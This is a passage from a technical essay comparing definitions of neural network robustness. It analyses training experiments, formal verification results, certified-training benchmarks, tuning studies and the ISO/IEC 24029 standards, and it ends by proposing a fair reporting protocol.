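A simpler explanation is that LR training used stricter parameters. It allowed the output to move by only 1 at the edge of the ball, while SR training allowed 10. Suppose PGD finds an image at the edge that moves the output by 8. The SR penalty is zero, so SR training doesn't reduce the movement, but the LR penalty is 8 − 1 = 7, so LR training does.

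The two penalties may in fact have differed in nothing else. PGD's final image usually has at least one pixel that has changed by the full ε. Under ℓ∞, the distance from x̂ is then exactly 0.1, and the LR penalty becomes

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − 10 · 0.1) = max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − 1).

This is the SR penalty with δ = 1. Whenever the search ends at the edge, both penalties correct the weights in the same way. The experiment may therefore have effectively compared SR training at δ = 1 with SR training at δ = 10, then tested both networks at δ = 10. The network trained at δ = 1 should do better on that test because its limit was stricter.

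The implication from LR to SR can't explain the 100% either, because Marabou never proved that the networks satisfied LR. A fairer test would compare LR at L = 10 with SR at δ = 1, or LR at L = 100 with SR at δ = 10. Within each pair, the two definitions allow the same change in output at the edge of the ball, so any remaining difference would come from the form of the definition.

The zeros for LR could be partly due to how strict the requirement is. If a score is linear near x̂ and depends on all 784 pixels, L = 10 limits the pixels' average absolute weight to 10/784, or about 0.013. SR with δ = 10 allows an average ten times as large. PGD could also contribute, because it trains mostly on points at the edge of the allowed region around x̂ and so is poorly suited to enforcing LR close to x̂.

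The other possible cause is the false counterexample at x̂ described for the drone controller, which would give 0% for every network, however smooth. The LR-trained Fashion-MNIST network resisted LR attacks, which is a reason to check for this, although the attack tests used the larger networks and a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust.

### Where the 34% may come from

Lipschitz robustness (LR) doesn't imply classification robustness (CR) without a condition on x̂, yet training for LR raised the share of images with proven CR from 1.5% to 34.0%. The margin condition may explain this, but that is an inference from the other figures, since the table doesn't give the margins.

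Under that condition, a proof of SR with δ = 10 protects the class only where the raw lead exceeds 20. If few images had such a lead on the SR-trained network, that could explain why its result was 65.8% for SR but only 2.0% for CR. The penalty used to train the LR network was meant to keep the movement near 1. Where it succeeded, a lead of just over 2 would be enough to protect the class, and many more images could have that lead.

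Marabou proved SR for every image it tested on the LR-trained network, so no score moves by more than 10 on those images. Any correctly classified image that really violates CR must therefore have a lead of at most 20 over the next-highest score. Running the network once on each of the 200 images would give the leads. If CR mostly held where the leads were large, that would support the explanation. If not, the scores may be moving together, which preserves the class even when the lead is small compared with the movement.

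### A probability threshold on raw scores

The ACR results have a separate problem because the experiments appear to have applied the probability threshold of 0.52 to raw scores, as mentioned in the section on approximate classification robustness.

The constraint accuracy of more than 98% fits this reading. With softmax, the network would have to classify that share of the random samples correctly, but no network in the accuracy table classified more than 88.8% of the Fashion-MNIST test images or 94.5% of the traffic signs correctly. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the preprint defines its measures over the training set, where accuracy is usually higher.

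The preprint's cross-entropy formula is also incomplete for these networks, because it takes the logarithm of the output, which is undefined for negative scores. The training program presumably applied softmax inside the ordinary loss, as common machine-learning libraries do, but not in the constraint.

In that case, training could reduce the ACR penalty by raising the ten biases of the last layer equally. This adds the same amount to every raw score, which can meet the threshold without changing the prediction. It also doesn't change how far the output moves, as long as no score reaches the upper limit. This could explain why ACR training did nothing against SR attacks. The failure may be weak evidence of how ACR would have performed with real probabilities.

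Since those experiments, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* has added an approximation of softmax on top of Marabou, so a new experiment could try to verify ACR as the theory defines it.

### Later training experiments

Two later studies of property-driven training use the same measures, but they train and test each network on the same property. Both share authors with the original comparison, so neither is an independent replication.

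In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues trained a convolutional MNIST network for SR with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Their fuzzy-logic network, described in the section on standard robustness, reached 92.18% constraint security under attack but lost 13 points of accuracy. DL2 reached almost the same security, 92.38%, and lost only 2.3 points, with an accuracy of 96.96%. For the same property, how much accuracy was lost therefore depended heavily on how the training method translated that property.

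The same study trained a controller for the gliding drone, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, to satisfy LR with L = 0.3 in a region near the target line. For the ordinary controller, the attack found a violation at every test point, although 57.81% of random samples satisfied the constraint. The attack found no violation at 71.88% of test points after training with DL2, and at 93.75% after training with a fuzzy logic. All these percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there were 64 test points and that the two methods differed on 14 of them. Prediction error rose to five times the ordinary controller's with DL2 and six times with the fuzzy logic. Flinkow and colleagues didn't use a verifier, so these results show only that LR training makes violations harder to find.

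The 2026 study by Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues does include proofs, from Marabou through Vehicle. Its main robustness experiments used ACR on raw scores and CR. For Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.2 and an ACR threshold of 0.6, the averages over five training runs, in per cent, were:

| Property | Training | Random samples | Attack with QLL loss | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR, raw scores | No constraint | 99.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
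| ACR, raw scores | DL2 | 100.0 | 39.4 | 15.2 |
| ACR, raw scores | STL or QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| CR | No constraint | 82.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CR | DL2 | 74.3 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| CR | STL | 80.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

With QLL, Marabou proved CR for 23.2% of the images. By contrast, ACR was proved for 99.0% of the checked images in networks that classified only 86.7% of the test set correctly. Unless the checked images were unusually easy, some of those ACR proofs must be for images the networks misclassify. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues acknowledge that limiting one raw score doesn't prevent a change of class.

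The shift in the biases described above could produce this result, because STL and QLL keep rewarding higher true-class scores and the shift doesn't increase cross-entropy. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but comparing the last layer's biases with those of an ordinary network would be a simple test.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues call CR the stronger of the two properties, which reverses the 2022 ordering. On raw scores, neither property implies the other. If the true class scores 0.5 and every other class scores below zero, the output satisfies CR but fails a threshold of 0.6. If the true class scores 1 and another class scores 2, the output meets the threshold but fails CR.

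### Weaker properties and easier proofs

A third Fashion-MNIST experiment in the 2026 study used a property weaker than CR. For a picture of clothing, the true class must score at least as high as every footwear class, and for a picture of footwear, at least as high as every clothing class. The network may therefore classify a shirt as a coat but not as a sandal. CR implies this property because CR requires the true class to have the highest score.

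At ε = 0.1, Marabou proved the property for 19.0% of the images on ordinary networks, 31.0% after DL2 training, and 97.4% with the best QLL setting. The clothing group leaves out trousers, and bags belong to neither group, so the formula is automatically true for these two classes, which make up a fifth of the dataset. Ordinary networks scored exactly 19.0% in all five runs, which suggests that 19% of the checked images were trousers or bags and that Marabou proved nothing for the rest. If so, it proved the property for about 15% of the remaining images with DL2 and 97% with QLL.

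This experiment also lets us compare three properties on networks trained for none of them. The ordinary Fashion-MNIST networks have the same average accuracy, 87.4%, in all three experiments, and Marabou checked each property at ε = 0.1. It proved ACR on raw scores for 41.0% of the images, the clothing and footwear property for 19.0%, and CR for none. The same kind of network can therefore look fairly robust or not robust at all, depending only on which property is checked.

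Tests with photographs of dice support the same conclusion. The network predicts which faces are visible, and opposite faces are never visible together. One property forbids predicting both faces of an opposite pair. A stronger one also requires the network to predict at least one of the two. With the same QLL setting and ε = 4/255, Marabou proved the weaker property for 69.7% of the test images and the stronger one for 14.7%, each on networks trained for that property. The gap is large, although there were only 68 test images and the results varied widely between runs.

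These results support one part of the 2021 account, that stronger properties are harder to achieve. They don't show that training for the stronger property is the best way to get the weaker one, because neither study trained some networks for CR and others for the clothing and footwear property, then tested both groups on the latter.

On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, Marabou proved CR for 34.0% of images on the LR-trained network of 2022, but for only 6.2% on the 2026 networks that DL2 trained directly for CR. This indirect comparison doesn't show that LR training is better for CR than CR training, because the later networks were convolutional and trained at ε = 0.2, and Marabou left another 34.4% of their images undecided.

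All these experiments rely on penalties at sampled inputs, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes as the weakest form of property-based training. Certified training gives stronger guarantees, for example by bounding the output over the whole ball at each step, but it usually supports fewer kinds of property. In *SMiLE*, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi work on a method meant to enforce a wider range of properties with full guarantees, including some that aren't tied to particular data points.

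## Why training methods are hard to compare without a common definition

Suppose one research group reports that its training method makes 98% of test images robust, and another group reports 61% for a different method. The first method could still be the worse one, because the two groups may have made different choices about:

- The property. Marabou proved one property for 41% of images and another for none on the same kind of Fashion-MNIST network.
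- The reference point. A constant classifier satisfies predicted-class CR on every image, but true-label CR on only about a tenth of MNIST.
- The norm. The same ε allows different changes under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1.
- The radius. Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before the network receives them. If that deviation is 0.25, an ε of 8/255 in the new units allows a change of only 2/255 in the original brightness.
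- The parameter values. The same δ, L or η can be strict for one network and trivial for another.
- The evidence. Random samples, attacks and proofs can give very different percentages for the same property.

### Multiplying every score by 0.01

Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 0.01 multiplies all of its raw scores by 0.01. The order of the scores stays the same, so the network makes the same decisions.

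Suppose the original network gives an image of a 7 a raw score of 30 for the digit 7 and 10 for the digit 1. For a perturbed image x at ℓ∞ distance 0.1 from the original, these scores are 12 and 25. The other digits score far lower and barely change. The table shows whether x violates each definition, with δ = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52 on raw scores.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
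| Scores for 7 and 1 at x̂ | 30 and 10 | 0.30 and 0.10 |
| Scores for 7 and 1 at x | 12 and 25 | 0.12 and 0.25 |
| Largest change in a score | 18 | 0.18 |
| CR | Violated | Violated |
| SR, which allows a change of 10 | Violated | Not violated |
| LR, which allows a change of 10 × 0.1 = 1 | Violated | Not violated |
| ACR | Not violated | Violated |

Dividing a network's outputs by 100 makes every output change 100 times smaller, so standard and Lipschitz robustness become easier to satisfy for any fixed δ or L. Approximate classification robustness becomes harder to satisfy because the true class's score drops below the threshold, and classification robustness doesn't change. A research group could therefore report a large improvement in standard and Lipschitz robustness without making the network's decisions more stable.

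This can also happen by accident, because training methods differ in how large they make the raw scores. A comparison at δ = 10 therefore partly measures score size.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Softmax alone doesn't solve the problem. If 7 and 1 are the only classes, the original network's softmax score for 7 falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The rescaled network's score falls only from 0.55 to 0.47, which would satisfy SR with δ = 0.1.

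One solution is to choose each network's softmax temperature by minimising cross-entropy on images not used in training. The rescaled network gets a temperature 100 times lower, so its softmax scores match the original's exactly. An inaccurate network may get a high temperature and flat scores, which makes SR easy to satisfy, so papers still have to report its accuracy alongside the SR result.

Another solution is to divide the output change by the margin at x̂. The margin is 20 for the original network and 0.20 for the rescaled one, so the ratio is 0.9 for both. However, the ratio becomes very large for images near a decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero. For LR, the safe radius from the Lipschitz-margin condition is also unaffected by rescaling, because the margin and L change by the same factor.

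Regression networks don't have this problem if their outputs have physical units. Multiplying a predicted braking distance by 0.01 makes it wrong, so the ordinary prediction error would reveal the change. Engineers only need to report δ or L with its units.

### Samples, attacks and proofs

Even when two groups agree on the property and all its parameters, they can use different kinds of evidence. Proofs give a lower limit on the true share of robust images, and attacks give an upper limit.

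The gap between the lower and upper limits can be wide. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes an MNIST example in which a fast verifier proved robustness for 14% of the images and a slower one for 22%. Together they covered 36%, and the upper limit was 48%, so the true share was between those two figures. A group that used only the fast verifier would have reported 14%.

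The figures also imply that no image passed both verifiers, since 14 and 22 add up to 36. This is surprising because the slower verifier is supposed to be more precise, but Maleki and colleagues say it often failed to reach a solution.

The choice of verifier can also favour a training method. Many verifiers replace the network with a simpler approximation, which is often accurate only for networks trained to keep it tight. A group that trains and tests with the same approximation can therefore report a higher share of inputs verified as robust than a group whose network is equally robust but wasn't trained with that approximation.

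### What current benchmarks fix

Research on certified training mostly uses true-label classification robustness (CR) under ℓ∞. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) requires the true class to have the highest raw score throughout the ℓ∞ ball, and its certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves this. The paper describes using only ℓ∞ as standard in the field.

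One training method compares a network's output at a perturbed image with a second network's scores for the original image, rather than with the label or the first network's own output for the original image. Its results can still be compared with those of other methods because the final test uses the label.

RobustBench, a public ranking that Francesco Croce and co-authors introduced in 2021, reports accuracy against the true label under a standard set of attacks. It has separate rankings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations.

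The annual competition for verifiers standardises even more. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines each test instance by a network, a property and a time limit. Teams run their tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In robustness tests, a counterexample is an input in the allowed region that the network assigns to any class other than the required one.

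The competition's format also allows other properties, including safety constraints. SR would also fit, because f(x̂) is a fixed list of numbers once the network has run on x̂, and a counterexample is an input that moves any of them up or down by more than δ. However, the competition compares verifiers on given networks, so its results don't rank training methods.

### What true-label CR makes comparable

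True-label classification robustness (CR) has clear advantages as a shared measure. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect it, and a constant classifier satisfies it only on images of the class it always predicts.

A common definition also lets researchers compare a proof for one method with an attack on another. If a verifier proves the property for 61% of images with one method, and an attack fails on only 58% of the same images with the other, the first method is better on those images. If the verifier proves it for only 50%, either method could be better.

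### What it hides

True-label classification robustness doesn't account for changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same, even if a doctor reads the score as a probability. It also doesn't apply to regression networks, which have no classes and so can't have a certified accuracy.

Results under different norms are hard to compare. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, each stored as 3,072 numbers. If all these numbers change by the same amount, a guarantee for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of only 0.009 each, or about 2.3 brightness levels. A guarantee for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers changes of up to eight levels each, but it guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031. Neither guarantee implies the other, so if one method scores 60% under ℓ2 and another scores 50% under ℓ∞, it is still unclear which is more robust.

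### How tuning changes the ranking

Agreeing on the property is not enough if some methods have better-tuned settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tested this with four main methods:

- Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a lowest and highest possible value for each neuron, layer by layer, and trains on the worst loss these ranges allow.
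- CROWN-IBP uses linear inequalities to tighten the ranges of the final scores.
- SABR calculates the ranges for only a small box around an input that PGD finds.
- MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the IBP loss and the loss at an input that PGD finds.

Each method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) against certified accuracy. Earlier researchers usually reported results for one setting per method. If one group favours clean accuracy and another favours certified accuracy, the difference between their results partly reflects those preferences.

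Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front. A setting belongs to this front if no other setting does at least as well on both accuracies and better on one. For each method, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials each. They then checked selected settings with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, in per cent. The setting for each method was picked from the front and compares well with an earlier published result.

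| Method | Published clean | Published certified | Tuned clean | Tuned certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 | 52.85 | 71.40 | 55.54 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | 76.78 | 59.86 |
| SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 81.96 | 64.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 79.95 | 63.99 |

In the published results, SABR's certified accuracy is 8.9 points higher than CROWN-IBP's. After tuning, the gap is 4.3 points, so about half of SABR's apparent advantage may have come from weaker tuning of CROWN-IBP. This estimate is rough because the gap depends on which settings one picks from the two fronts.

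Tuning mattered even more on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With ε = 1/255, it raised SABR's clean accuracy from 28.85% to 40.61% and its certified accuracy from 20.46% to 28.86%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, so the newer methods had no clear overall lead. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, tuned IBP, the oldest method, reached 94.00% certified accuracy, compared with 93.73% for MTL-IBP.

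The MNIST difference is too small to support a conclusion. When the researchers retrained with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points, so they treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it is larger than that.

### Limits of the tuning study

Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings for their main results on the test set, to keep the results comparable with earlier work. They call this practice problematic. The search can pick settings that happen to suit the test images.

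The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen using 20% of the training images. The fronts were worse throughout at ε = 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. But if the networks trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, some of the drop in performance could be due to having less data.

The search may also have missed good settings because it ranked them with fast, incomplete verifiers, and the slower verifier sometimes ranked them differently. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, where 1 means the same order.

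### The same networks under different evidence

In a separate check, Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with settings from earlier papers and tested them with both a fast verifier and an attack. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, in per cent:

| Method | Clean | Proved by fast verifier | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35 | 53.21 | 57.50 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26 | 53.97 | 57.82 |
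| SABR | 79.66 | 46.29 | 64.06 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04 | 50.09 | 68.76 |

IBP and CROWN-IBP rank ahead of SABR and MTL-IBP under the fast verifier but behind them under the attack. Both columns use the same property, reference point, norm, radius and networks, so the order changes only because the evidence comes from a verifier in one and an attack in the other.

A slower verifier can narrow the gap. The published result for MTL-IBP was 51.35% with a fast verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. The 63.24% is higher than the 57.50% of images on which the attack fails against IBP, which suggests that MTL-IBP is more robust, although the figures come from different training runs.

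Allowing more time for verification doesn't always change the comparison. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. For SABR at ε = 2/255, it cut total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227.

### General templates

Some researchers have tried to describe all forms of robustness in one framework. In 2019, Tommaso Dreossi and co-authors proposed a general formalisation of adversarial inputs. Under their definition, the application must allow the input, and the input must be close enough to the original and cause a specified unwanted behaviour. A network is robust if no such input exists.

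All four definitions fit this template, with a violation of P as the unwanted behaviour. The template makes differences between definitions easy to state, but it doesn't specify the distance, radius or behaviour, so two groups can both use it and still get results they can't compare.

*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2020) requires robustness to be defined separately from accuracy, so a constant classifier is always maximally robust. It also requires the definition to be independent of the testing tool, so an attack's success rate only estimates robustness.

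The basic measure is the probability that an input drawn from a distribution of perturbed inputs around x̂ keeps the class predicted at x̂. If the distribution is uniform over the ball, requiring this probability to be 1 gives predicted-class CR, under mild conditions on the classifier. Averaging the probability over many images gives a score for robustness to random perturbations.

This framework treats the output as a class, so it can't express standard, Lipschitz or approximate classification robustness. It also excludes true-label classification robustness, the measure that current benchmarks use, because a constant classifier fails it on most images. Under the framework's rules, that measure combines robustness with accuracy and so doesn't count as a robustness measure.

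Tibo and colleagues also show how to connect accuracy and stability. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of inputs, and a perturbation changes the true class in 1% of cases and the prediction in 4%. The classifier is then right on at least 95 − 1 − 4 = 90% of the perturbed inputs. Groups that report accuracy and stability separately can use this to calculate a lower bound on the accuracy users would see.

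### Robustness as a probability

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strict for systems that nobody is attacking. They propose a probabilistic version of Lipschitz robustness. With D as the distribution of real inputs and p as the allowed probability of failure, it requires

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · |x′ − x|, given that |x′ − x| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − p,

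where x and x′ are independent draws from D. With p = 0.01, for example, at least 99% of close pairs must satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

This definition describes the whole input distribution instead of separate balls, and it ignores violations that almost never occur. It suits random sensor noise better than deliberate attacks. The experiments with random samples showed that a network can satisfy the definition on almost every sample and still have a violation close to almost every image. Because the definition uses L, rescaling also makes it easier to meet.

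The definition is hard to apply to images because close pairs are rare. If the 784 pixels of an image drawn from D were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, two images would have values within 0.1 of each other at a given pixel 19% of the time. The probability that this holds for all 784 pixels is 0.19⁷⁸⁴, which is less than one in 10⁵⁶⁵. Real images are more alike than this, but the example shows why drawing pairs of images at random doesn't work as a way to find close ones.

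The printed algorithm also has a gap. It adds up the probabilities of violations and compares the total with p, but the definition concerns only close pairs, so the total has to be divided by the probability that a pair is close. Unless the estimates already include this step, almost any network would pass in the example. Mangal and colleagues describe no experiments and say they were still implementing the algorithm.

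Researchers comparing two training methods with this definition would need to use the same input distribution D for both. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution if the real one is unknown, but then the result may not apply to the inputs a system receives in use.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". This definition covers far more than ε-balls, including hardware failures, but is too general to test directly. Part 1 therefore treats statistical tests, formal proofs and empirical trials as partial indicators that evaluators should combine.

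Part 2, a standard published in 2023, covers formal methods. Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft of Part 3 on 28 April 2026, and the ISO catalogue still listed it as under development in June 2026.

The December 2025 draft of Part 3 separates several properties that people call robustness. Stability means that the output stays the same. When that output is a classifier's predicted class, stability is close to classification robustness with respect to the predicted class. Sensitivity concerns whether the output stays within a given neighbourhood, which is close to standard robustness. Reachability concerns whether a network-controlled system can enter a given set of states, and relevance concerns which inputs influence the output. The draft doesn't specify a single property to use for every system.

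The draft requires organisations to set and justify thresholds before the assessment. This would prevent them from choosing δ after seeing which value makes their method look best. But two organisations can follow the same process with different perturbations and thresholds, so their pass rates still aren't comparable.

Some of the draft's measures also have problems. One equates greater robustness with a smaller drop in performance. In the table of retrained networks, the attack lowers accuracy by 9.9 points for IBP and 11.3 for MTL-IBP, so IBP counts as more robust even though MTL-IBP is more accurate both with and without the attack.

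Another measure uses entropy, which is low when the softmax scores put almost all the probability on one class. Lower entropy across predictions suggests greater robustness, according to the draft. If an engineer multiplies all the raw scores by 100, the entropy falls almost to zero for most images, but no decision becomes more stable. The same change makes SR and LR on raw scores 100 times harder to meet, so the network would look more robust by entropy but less robust by SR and LR.

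### One definition or several

The main argument for a single definition is that it would stop researchers from choosing the property on which their own method does best. It would also let them compare new results directly with earlier ones. For classifiers, true-label CR is the best candidate because it has one parameter and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

No single definition suits every system. A letter-sorting machine needs the right class, a doctor may need stable probabilities, and a drone needs bounded changes in its control signal. If everyone optimises certified accuracy, a method that makes probabilities much more stable will look like no improvement.

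Researchers can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by agreeing on one baseline for each type of task and adding the property the application needs. True-label classification robustness could be the baseline for classifiers, and standard robustness, measured in physical units, could be the baseline for regression. Researchers would still have to agree on the norm and radius and, for regression, on δ, which depends on the application.

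### A reporting protocol for two methods

Suppose the groups that reported 98% and 61% both trained digit classifiers on MNIST. Group A used an SR penalty, and 98% of random samples satisfied SR with δ = 10 on raw scores. Group B used certified training and proved true-label CR at ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞ for 61% of images. The groups could compare their results fairly as follows.

1. Before training, they write down two properties. The first is true-label CR under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with ties counted as violations. The second is SR over the same ball with δ = 0.05 under ℓ∞, comparing softmax scores with those at x̂.
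2. They use the same architecture, training data and number of tuning trials. They choose all settings, including the softmax temperature, on images held out from training.
3. They train each final setting with five random seeds and report the spread.
4. They test every network for both properties on the same 1,000 test images, with the same attack, verifier and time limit. The verifier has to support softmax, as PyRAT does, which came third in the 2025 competition.
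5. For each property, they report the share of images with a proof and the share with no known violation. The difference between them is the share that remains undecided.

The results might look like this, with invented averages in per cent:

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97 | 94 |
| True-label CR, proved | 35 | 61 |
| True-label CR, no known violation | 54 | 66 |
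| SR, proved | 30 | 12 |
| SR, no known violation | 41 | 20 |

Method B is better for classification robustness, because it is proved to satisfy the property on 61% of the images, while method A can satisfy it on at most 54%. With 1,000 images, each share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the gap. Method A is better for standard robustness, because it is proved to satisfy that property on 30% of the images, while method B can satisfy it on at most 20%. The original figures of 98% and 61% did not show either result.

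A company that sorts letters by the predicted digit would choose method B based on these results. A company that passes the probabilities to another program might prefer method A, even though standard robustness is proved for fewer than a third of that method's images.

Both companies would still be comparing one setting per method. If they have enough computing time, they should repeat steps 2 to 5 with several weights for the robustness loss, because with a different weight method A might match method B's 61% but lose a few points of clean accuracy.
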